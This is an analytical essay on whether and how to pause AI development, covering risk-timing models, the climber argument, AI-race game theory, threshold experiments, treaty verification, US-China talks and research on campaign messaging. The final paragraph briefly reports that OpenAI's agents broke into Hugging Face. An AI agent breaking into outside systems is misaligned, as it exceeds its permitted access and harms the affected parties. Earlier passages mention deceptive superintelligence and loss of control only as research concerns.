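Suppose that at today's speed the background risk is 2% and the transition risk is 20%. The best speed is then about a third of today's, which lowers the sum of the two risks from 22% to about 13%. Stopping forever would still be the worst choice, because the background risk would keep accumulating. The theory can therefore support slowing AI drastically while ruling out permanent stagnation.

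Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also concerns a general acceleration that speeds up every kind of technology equally. Halting only AI would still let people develop vaccines and other defences, though probably more slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds danger, and people who fear a race to superintelligence expect both conditions to hold.

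Readers of Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper raised related doubts. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that even rich countries build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. Another commenter, on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, pointed out that the case for speed may fail if the risk peaks high enough, as it could with AI, and that people could lower the peak by spending more on safety instead of rushing past it.

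How long to wait depends on how the yearly background risk compares with the yearly improvement in AI safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else, and to increase it if not. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that a 10% chance of a non-AI existential catastrophe in a century is roughly 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

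*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also uses a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and assumes that the risk of launching the AI falls by a tenth each year. Balancing the two gives a launch point of about 1%. The same balance gives very different answers for people who care mainly about their own survival:

| Whose survival counts | Background risk per year | AI risk at which to launch |
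| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 1% |
| An average person's, using Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 7% |
| An average person's, using Bostrom's 40 remaining years | 2.5% | 20% |

If the risk starts at 20%, reducing it to 1% would take about 28 years, and the chance of extinction from another cause in that time would be about 3%. The delay would be worthwhile for humanity, but many people alive today would die before the launch.

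Waiting for proof of safety can also be a mistake. Once the AI risk is down to 1%, waiting another decade adds about as much background risk as the AI risk it could possibly remove. Carlsmith criticizes advocates who demand near certainty without accounting for this added risk. The background risk could also rise during a pause, for instance if existing AI helps more people make biological weapons. Carlsmith notes that this is a reason for any pause to begin before AI has that ability.

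### Can researchers make AI safe without building it?

Many safety researchers want more capable models to study. They can't learn much about how a deceptive superintelligence would behave from a model too weak to deceive its developers. More capable models could also do some of the research, which matters because, as Carlsmith says, human alignment researchers (who try to make an AI's goals match what its makers intend) are scarce and slow.

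A month of pause may be worth more later. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a fallback plan for a world that can't agree on a pause. Cautious companies in the lead would save their extra time for the last moment, when they could do alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous and thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival.

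The plan makes the best use of a pause that can last only a short time. If a pause could last for decades, there would be less need to save it for the end. Waiting could also make a pause less effective. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI, examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. And because the danger threshold is unknown, the model that developers build to study the danger may be the one that causes it.

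Researchers also still have plenty to learn from today's models, which nobody fully understands, and a pause could let them keep experimenting. Carlsmith wants any pause to provide enough computing power for this work, including for AI systems that do safety research. He thinks of restraint as a series of gates that developers pass through by meeting a safety standard at each one, so researchers would eventually get stronger models to study.

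Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt to enhance human intelligence first, because they think alignment is too hard for people at present levels of intelligence. Carlsmith expects most biological methods to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop them and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might produce faster researchers, but fewer than 500 people work directly on that now. Safety progress would still be possible under a total ban on stronger models, but it would rely on slower and less certain methods.

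### A climber who is bound to fall

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), uses height to make a different point. A rock climber four feet off the ground asks you for chalk, and you are certain that she will fall sooner or later. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it's kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

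Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will probably be.
3. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

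Cappelen and colleagues discuss an argument that safety measures do more harm than good. They find this conclusion implausible and offer it as a puzzle for anyone who supports AI safety work to solve.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They also think near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, which needs no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

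People who favour mitigation would put a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think the net has the same weaknesses as other safeguards and may also encourage the climber to go higher. But they admit that handholds, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab, could be a great idea.

Holism, as Cappelen and colleagues call it, means considering what happens beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first place destroyed will be the larger town, but you will still have saved 2,000 lives. Other holists hope that people will learn from a failure, or think AI's benefits will outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues think people would have trouble applying the lessons quickly enough, and they doubt that anyone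 can be confident about the benefits. They concede that the village case is a real complication if disaster is coming anyway.

The argument that safety measures increase harm by delaying failure can also fail if AI development stops at some point, because the danger comes from using safety work as a reason to continue. Suppose AI advances one level at a time, and a first failure at level n does n² units of harm. Each level carries a 20% chance of failure without safety measures and 10% with them. If AI keeps advancing until it fails, the safety measures raise the average harm from 45 to 190. If it stops for good after level 5, they lower the average from 5.7 to 4.0.

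So the climber analogy conflicts with the bus argument less than it first appears to. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their reasoning. Their argument does weaken the case for a pause that ends once developers have fixed the failures they can see, because the next failure would then come from a more powerful system.

### Against any stop, or only a bad one?

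The background danger is the only one that counts against every stop, because humanity faces it during each year of waiting, however well governments design the policy. That danger is about 0.1% a year for humanity as a whole. This is a strong reason not to wait forever, but a weak reason to refuse a pause of several years if AI carries a risk of 10% or more and the extra time makes AI safer.

A halt has no planned end, so the risk that it becomes permanent is a serious objection, and overhang makes a long halt harder to enforce. How much either problem affects a pause depends on the pause's design. A pause is less likely to become permanent if developers can meet the condition for ending it, and less likely to end in a sudden jump in capabilities if the limits rise gradually. Researchers' need for advanced models is an objection to a ban that leaves them nothing to work with, but not to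 one that lets them use existing models, and stronger ones once the safety standard is met. Each of these remedies also gives someone a way to restart development, and that person may misjudge how close the danger threshold is.

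## Can one company or country stop if others go on?

A bus driver can make the passengers safe by braking, but when an AI company stops, its rivals can keep going. If one of them crosses the danger threshold, the people who stopped will die with everyone else. If none of them does, the rivals will end up with the customers and perhaps the power. A company or government can therefore accept every premise about the cliff and still have a reason to keep going.

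### Two drivers

Suppose two countries each decide whether to stop or go on, without knowing what the other will do. A country that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If the builder loses control, both countries lose 90. If both go on, each has an even chance of building it first, and if both stop, nothing changes. The table gives the average result for one of the countries.

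| This country | Its rival | Result if the risk of losing control is 5% | Result if the risk is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Goes on | Stops | 5 | −10 |
| Goes on | Goes on | −4.5 | −18 |
| Stops | Goes on | −14 | −26 |

At either level of risk, both countries would rather stop together than race, and the worst outcome for each is to stop alone.

With a 5% risk, going on is better whatever the rival does, so both countries go on and get −4.5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% risk, building a superintelligence is a bad bet even for a country with no competition. A country should then do whatever it expects its rival to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other.

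The example's numbers are invented, but its model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong. If W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a disaster, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% in the example, where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and would be 1% if a disaster were 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that, by the AI companies' own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible.

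Possible doesn't mean likely, because each side also needs enough confidence in the other. If p is the risk, a country in the example should stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is above

(1 − p)·W / (p·D)

If the risk is 10%, a company or country would have to be certain that the others will stop before it stops too. At 20% it needs to be 44% confident, and at 50% only 11%. So the more dangerous people think AI is, the less they need to trust each other before stopping. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues for building trust between companies on the related ground that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

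Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, draw the line between the two games in a different way. Their countries choose between careful and accelerated development. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

(0.5 − x)·(A − B) > c

where A and B are the payoffs for finishing first and second, x is the careful country's chance of finishing first anyway, and c is the harm that hasty development does to both. If x is 0.25 and finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, accelerating gains 2, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma only if c is below 2. A believable promise to share the benefits would make A − B smaller. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

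### When it pays to stop alone

The table is based on the assumption that two countries racing are no more likely to lose control than one country working alone. If haste makes developers careless, a country might do better by stopping even when its rival won't. In the 20% column, a country that stops alone loses 26. It would lose more by joining the race if that raised the risk from 20% to above about 29%.

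Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when countries would choose to pause out of self-interest. (Two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.) In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. C is the harm from that catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning.

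| Position of two bitter rivals | Both race | In between | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | C below 1.6 | each pauses only if it expects the other to | C above 8.9 |
| One far ahead | C below 1.4 | the leader pauses and the other races | C above 3.6 |

The second row applies their formulas to a leader that would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. Such a leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but the country behind may see that caution as its only chance to catch up.

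These figures probably overstate countries' willingness to stop. A country that "pauses" in this model can still build superintelligence first, only more safely, whereas a real halt would give up that chance. Roussel and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder with more than two countries.

They find that uncertainty about who could win the race makes a pause more attractive, because a country that isn't sure of winning has less to gain by taking risks. Uncertainty about where the danger begins can make a pause less attractive.

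### Ten players and an unknown threshold

The best evidence comes from experiments that the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed to study climate negotiations, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) reports results for 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten.

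Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. A separate €20 payment ensured that nobody lost money overall. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. They then bought their chips once, all at the same time.

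Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere within a range around 150, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Average number of chips bought | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
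| 145 to 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a chance of 30 to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 55% | none |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 46% | none |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 18% | none for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |

The first and last rows come from the pair's earlier paper, published in the journal PNAS in 2012. That paper also found that uncertainty about the threshold's location affected cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not.

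Cooperation collapsed as the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicts. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. That comes to €1.50 when R is 10, €0.75 when R is 20 and €0.15 when R is 100. A selfish player therefore stops buying expensive chips once R is above 15.8. Below that, fear of the threshold is enough to keep the group cooperating, or as Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

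Uncertainty about the threshold made the groups buy half as many chips, but a single person in charge of all ten accounts would have bought a third more. With a known threshold, that person would buy 150 chips, leaving €12.50 in each account. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, the best plan is to buy all 200 and be sure of keeping €10 in each account, because every extra chip protects all ten accounts at once.

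If only one developer were building AI, not knowing where the danger threshold lies would give it a reason to stop early. With many developers, the same uncertainty can weaken each one's reason to do its share, which is a serious problem for the bus argument. Campaigners who stress that nobody knows where the threshold is may persuade people that humanity should stop while making it harder for companies and countries to agree to stop.

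The players also knew what they ought to do. When the range was widest, they pledged slightly more on average than when the threshold was known (15.8 chips versus 14.7), but then bought only about half of what they had pledged.

### From poker chips to extinction

A student who lost €15 still left with money, so the experiment alone is a poor basis for predicting what governments will do about extinction. The theory suggests that higher stakes make cooperation easier. The limit of 15.8 is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so if the loss were €150 instead of €15, the limit would be 158, and players should cooperate even with the widest range in the experiment. People who expect an AI catastrophe to kill everyone may be in that position, but those who think it unlikely, or who expect to earn billions by going on, may not be.

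AI is also harder because the danger comes from whichever company goes furthest. Generous players can make up for a selfish one because poker chips add up, but careful AI companies can't make up for a reckless one, so nine companies that stop may achieve very little if a tenth goes on.

On the other hand, the students were anonymous, played for real only once and could not punish anyone. Governments deal with each other for decades and can inspect, reward and retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, countries need this kind of enforcement, and they point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly through trade restrictions. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

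Companies and countries could agree on a limit that everyone can see, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They could then tell whether a company had exceeded the limit without knowing where the cliff is. The players could have done something similar by agreeing to buy 200 chips, and many of them proposed that. But an agreed limit helps only if somebody can check who respects it.

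### What companies say they want

Employees of AI companies describe their situation as a trust problem. In *Pacing the Frontier*, which thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for tools to control the pace of AI development because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together.

The letter appeared on July 28, 2026, with more than 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment among the signatories. Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

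The letter's signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later, with a third party's support. People who were willing to stop with others but not alone would behave this way, but so would people who liked the idea of stopping and never meant to do it, since signing a letter is easy. The tools the letter asks for would help to tell these groups apart by letting outsiders see who had actually slowed down.

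OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay, both in 2026, show that a company can stop briefly on its own despite competition. But a company that stopped for a year, rather than a few weeks, would lose its place.

The US government could make its own companies stop together, which would remove the rivalry between them. It has already used export controls to take Anthropic's strongest models off the market for several weeks. Those controls restricted access, not training, but they show that the government can act quickly against a leading company.

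### What would an American pause buy?

If only the United States stopped, the benefit would depend on how far behind China is and how fast it can advance alone. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone could download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The real American lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

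Suppose American companies would reach the danger threshold in twelve months if nobody stopped. The table shows when Chinese companies would reach it if the Americans stopped today.

| China's lag | At the present American pace | At half that pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If Chinese companies kept advancing at the same pace, an American pause would delay the catastrophe by only three to six months. It would also give those companies the lead and the decision about when to stop. The delay would be much longer if they progressed more slowly without American models to learn from, or without American chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States had just tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

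Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Chinese developers' record as followers doesn't show how fast they would progress if they were leading and had to work out the next steps themselves.

A short American pause could still be worthwhile as a first step toward a joint one. If China's leaders also think a race could kill everyone, seeing the United States stop would give them evidence that they could safely do the same. The United States could announce that it would resume after three months unless China joined in. That would put the American lead at risk but wouldn't give China long to get ahead.

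### What a treaty would have to check

Under a treaty, countries could stop without giving away the lead, provided that each side could tell whether the other was obeying. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, which data centres have enough of them to train a powerful model, and whether those data centres are training new models or just running existing ones. Inspectors couldn't tell training from running by counting chips alone, since companies can use the same chips for both.

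Under a proposal from MIRI, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use for training, track AI chips and verify how they were used. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations easier to hide. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Developers would need its approval for large training runs, and nobody could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety.

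The obvious objection to a treaty is that somebody would cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, argued in 2024 that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign a treaty would also see what it could gain by breaking it. He thought "breakout" would be too easy, since being a few months behind might mean being behind forever. Hunter Ash, another critic quoted in the essay, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can keep those in reserve to deter an attack, while a country that has agreed not to build superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds it first.

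Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that this also makes a race more dangerous. If the first superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, other nuclear powers have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The owner might also lose control of the superintelligence, or the few people in charge might use it to take over their own country. Governments that understood these dangers would have little reason to cheat unless they expected others to.

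They also think cheating would be hard to hide. Satellites can detect the construction of an enormous data centre, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could catch some of what satellites miss. A secret project with 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, would use 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes.

That reply is good for now, but it will get weaker. Joe Carlsmith cited a rate of improvement at which the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, the same project would need only about 4,400 chips and less than 7 megawatts after three years. Developers might also learn to divide a training run among many small sites. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge both possibilities. A long-lasting treaty would therefore have to restrict research into better methods, which inspectors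 can't see in satellite images.

Inspection doesn't have to be perfect. In the 20% column of the payoff table, a country loses by going on alone even if nobody catches it, so inspectors only need to reassure each side that the other has stopped. In the 5% column, a country that cheats gets 5 if nobody notices, but −4.5 if its rival notices in time to rejoin the race. Cheating therefore has a negative expected payoff if the chance of being detected in time is above 53%. But noticing in time could be hard if AI is speeding up its own development.

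Inspections can reveal military secrets, so a government may refuse to let foreigners into a data centre that also serves its armed forces. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training sites separate from military computing, so that inspectors can visit those sites without learning about military systems. They admit that this wouldn't work for AI in general, which has too many ordinary uses.

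Somebody has to respond to a violation. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman hope that the fear of such a conflict would usually be enough. That fear may deter a rational government that knows what its rivals can see, but good inspections would be just as important for preventing an attack on a data centre that was following the rules.

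### Trump and Xi

No government has agreed to anything like this. The United States and China began top-level talks on the subject in 2026, and in September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

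Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

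Such talks can help in a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues argue that two countries can cooperate only if both believe the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and each knows that the other believes it. A channel for reporting accidents could help establish that. But a rule about military decisions governs how armies use AI, and both countries could follow it while training more powerful models as fast as they can.

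The two governments also seem to want different things. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Xi's position is easier for him to take, since a country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement that slows the country ahead. Even on the narrower question of military AI, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

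## How do campaigners use the analogy, and does it persuade?

No government has agreed to halt AI development, so people who want a halt or a long pause have to build support for one. Some of them talk about cliffs and brakes, while others talk about races or planes, or use no analogy, depending on their audience and goals.

### Letters, slogans and a plea

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose the six-month pause if AI laboratories refused it. The letter's main image was an out-of-control race. The closest it came to a cliff was a pun at the end, in a wish for a long "AI summer" instead of an unprepared rush into a fall. The race image suited the request because a company in a race might welcome a pause that also binds its rivals.

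PauseAI, which began the same year, holds protests and lobbies politicians. Holly Elmore founded its American branch. In an online discussion with people who also feared AI but wanted to time a pause carefully, she advised slamming on the brakes before the cliff and worrying about the benefits afterwards. She thinks campaigners weaken their position when they call a pause unrealistic, because what is realistic depends partly on what the public demands.

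The slogan "Pause AI" leaves unclear who should pause. One critic in the discussion feared that an American pause would let rivals catch up, and wanted campaigners to ask for an international agreement. Elmore said she had an international pause in mind, though she thought an American one would help too. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), she also discussed overhang and safety research during a pause.

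ControlAI mainly addresses lawmakers and asks them to prohibit superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent anyone from building it for 20 years. The path metaphor implies a destination, which may matter to a politician who wants to know what happens after the bus stops.

The Future of Life Institute made a much bigger demand in October 2025 than it had in 2023. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban is therefore a pause, though possibly a very long one. The institute announced a coalition that included AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, national security staff and actors. The statement is very short and mentions no vehicle or cliff. That probably helped it attract signatories, since people could sign without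 agreeing on how a catastrophe would happen.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, introduces a March 2026 video in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* The video was meant to be accessible to people who had never thought about the subject. It sends viewers to a web page where they can learn more, build skills or look for work on the problem, but doesn't demand a halt. The presenter, Aric Floyd, wrote that he felt more worried after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that he couldn't get a plane analogy from Soares out of his head. He talks about it at the end of the video.

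In a March 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had already used a plane analogy, asking readers whether they would board if half the plane's engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash that killed everyone on it. Their analogy is about refusing to set off, rather than stopping a journey that has already begun, as in the bus story. Unlike the bus story, it also gives a probability and allows for engineers who are less worried.

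Some campaigners describe AI development as a race toward a cliff. The London Futurists podcast's reading list for an episode with Elmore includes a MIRI piece called "The AI industry is racing toward a precipice". In a November 2026 plea to people who build AI, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked them to walk away from work on general superintelligence and on AI that rapidly improves itself. Responding to the objection about China, he wrote that there is little benefit in finishing first "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff".

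His image suits that purpose better than the bus because it includes the competitors and undermines their reason for competing. But it will persuade only people who already believe in the danger. A government that expects to control its superintelligence will still want to win the race.

### What the listener sees

The bus story makes it easy to see why someone might want to stop at once. Every second of driving brings the bus closer to the cliff, the driver is in as much danger as the passengers, and nobody gets a second try after going over. These points are harder to grasp when stated literally. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The bus story describes a more familiar danger, since almost everyone has sat in a vehicle and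 worried about the driver.

The story is clear partly because it leaves so much out. It has one driver and a definite cliff, whereas AI has many drivers and researchers disagree about the danger. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a late-2022 survey of 327 people from the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for researchers who work on language and computers, in which 36% found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. The survey predates most of the recent progress in AI, so the share might be higher now.

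The analogy also leaves out the benefits of AI, because the bus isn't going anywhere the passengers want to be. Elmore and Ralston each have an answer to this, but someone who hears only the analogy won't hear either one. Elmore puts off the question of benefits until AI development has stopped. Ralston accepts that advanced AI would save lives, but he thinks specialized systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars can do that without the danger, and that people have barely begun to use the general models they already have.

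### Beasts and viruses

Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can change what people want to do about a problem. The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions contained the same crime statistics.

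The students then suggested what Addison should do. In the beast group, 74% of the suggestions favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The rest favoured social reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most cited the statistics. In a second experiment the two reports differed by one word, and the gap was almost as large (71% and 54%).

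The metaphor's position also mattered. In another version of the experiment, people chose a subject to investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When it came at the end, it had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. A campaigner applying this finding would tell the bus story before giving the arguments. The same order would also suit someone who didn't want the arguments examined too closely.

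These experiments compared two metaphors with each other, so they couldn't show whether either works better than plain language. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that simply called crime a "problem". They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. People ranked five policies, and the researchers scored each person's top two choices from 0 (both social reform) to 2 (both enforcement).

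The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average scores were 1.05 for those who read about crime as a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a problem. But reading about crime did change people's preferences. In the Dutch experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before people read the text to 1.44 after, whichever version they had read.

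Steen and colleagues followed up a later study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, which used a list of policies, so their results don't directly overturn the earlier findings from open answers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime, but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning.

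A broader review is more useful than the single example of crime in Addison for guessing what the bus story might do. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, that each compared a political metaphor with a non-metaphorical message. The review excluded the original beast and virus study. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

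The last column below estimates what percentage of people would agree, with the metaphor, with a view that 50% would hold without it. This rough conversion assumes that opinions follow a bell curve.

| Experiments or outcome | Effect (d) | Agreement, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 91 experiments | 0.11 | 54% |
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 52% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 59% |
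| Effect on beliefs | 0.29 | 61% |
| Effect on attitudes, such as policy preferences | 0.10 | 54% |
| Effect on intentions to act | not significant | |

On the same scale, the gap between the first beast and virus groups comes to about 0.5, far more than anything in the table.

A metaphorical word is a single term, such as "battle" for a political debate, while a metaphorical concept organizes the whole message, as when a journalist covers an election as a game. The bus story is probably closer to a concept, because the listener has to reason about brakes and distances. However, concepts had only half as much effect on scientific and educational topics, including climate change, as on other topics (0.11 compared with 0.23). The true effects may be smaller, since Brugman and colleagues found some signs that experiments with strong results were more likely to be published. None of the 91 experiments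 measured what people did.

No published experiment appears to have tested the cliff image itself. A good experiment would compare the bus story with the same argument stated literally. If the true effect were 0.11 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Tests of messages about AI

The 2023 letter didn't lead to a pause, but *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay by a supporter, argues that it widened what politicians were willing to discuss. The letter's effect on the public was harder to see. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" after the letter or after similar events later. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

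Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for groups that want the public to demand AI regulation, also tested messages directly. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out what would make them sign a petition or contact a politician. Respondents saw four messages at a time from a set of 18, and each time picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

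A ranking like this can't show that a message fails, because something has to come last even if every message works. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower its score, as happened with mental health. But the result is still a warning to anyone who opens with the cliff analogy, because in a campaign, extinction does compete with other worries for people's attention.

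People who hear a longer argument can become more worried. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, followed by a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

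| How much people had heard before | Number | Average change in estimated risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | up 12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | up 10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | up 3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | down 4 points |

The average estimate for all 89 rose from about 51% to 57%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, and the fall among experts comes from two of them. There was no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may also have given a higher number to be polite. The study tested about an hour of argument, so it is weak evidence of how much a single image would change anyone's estimate.

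A real accident may be more convincing than either. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

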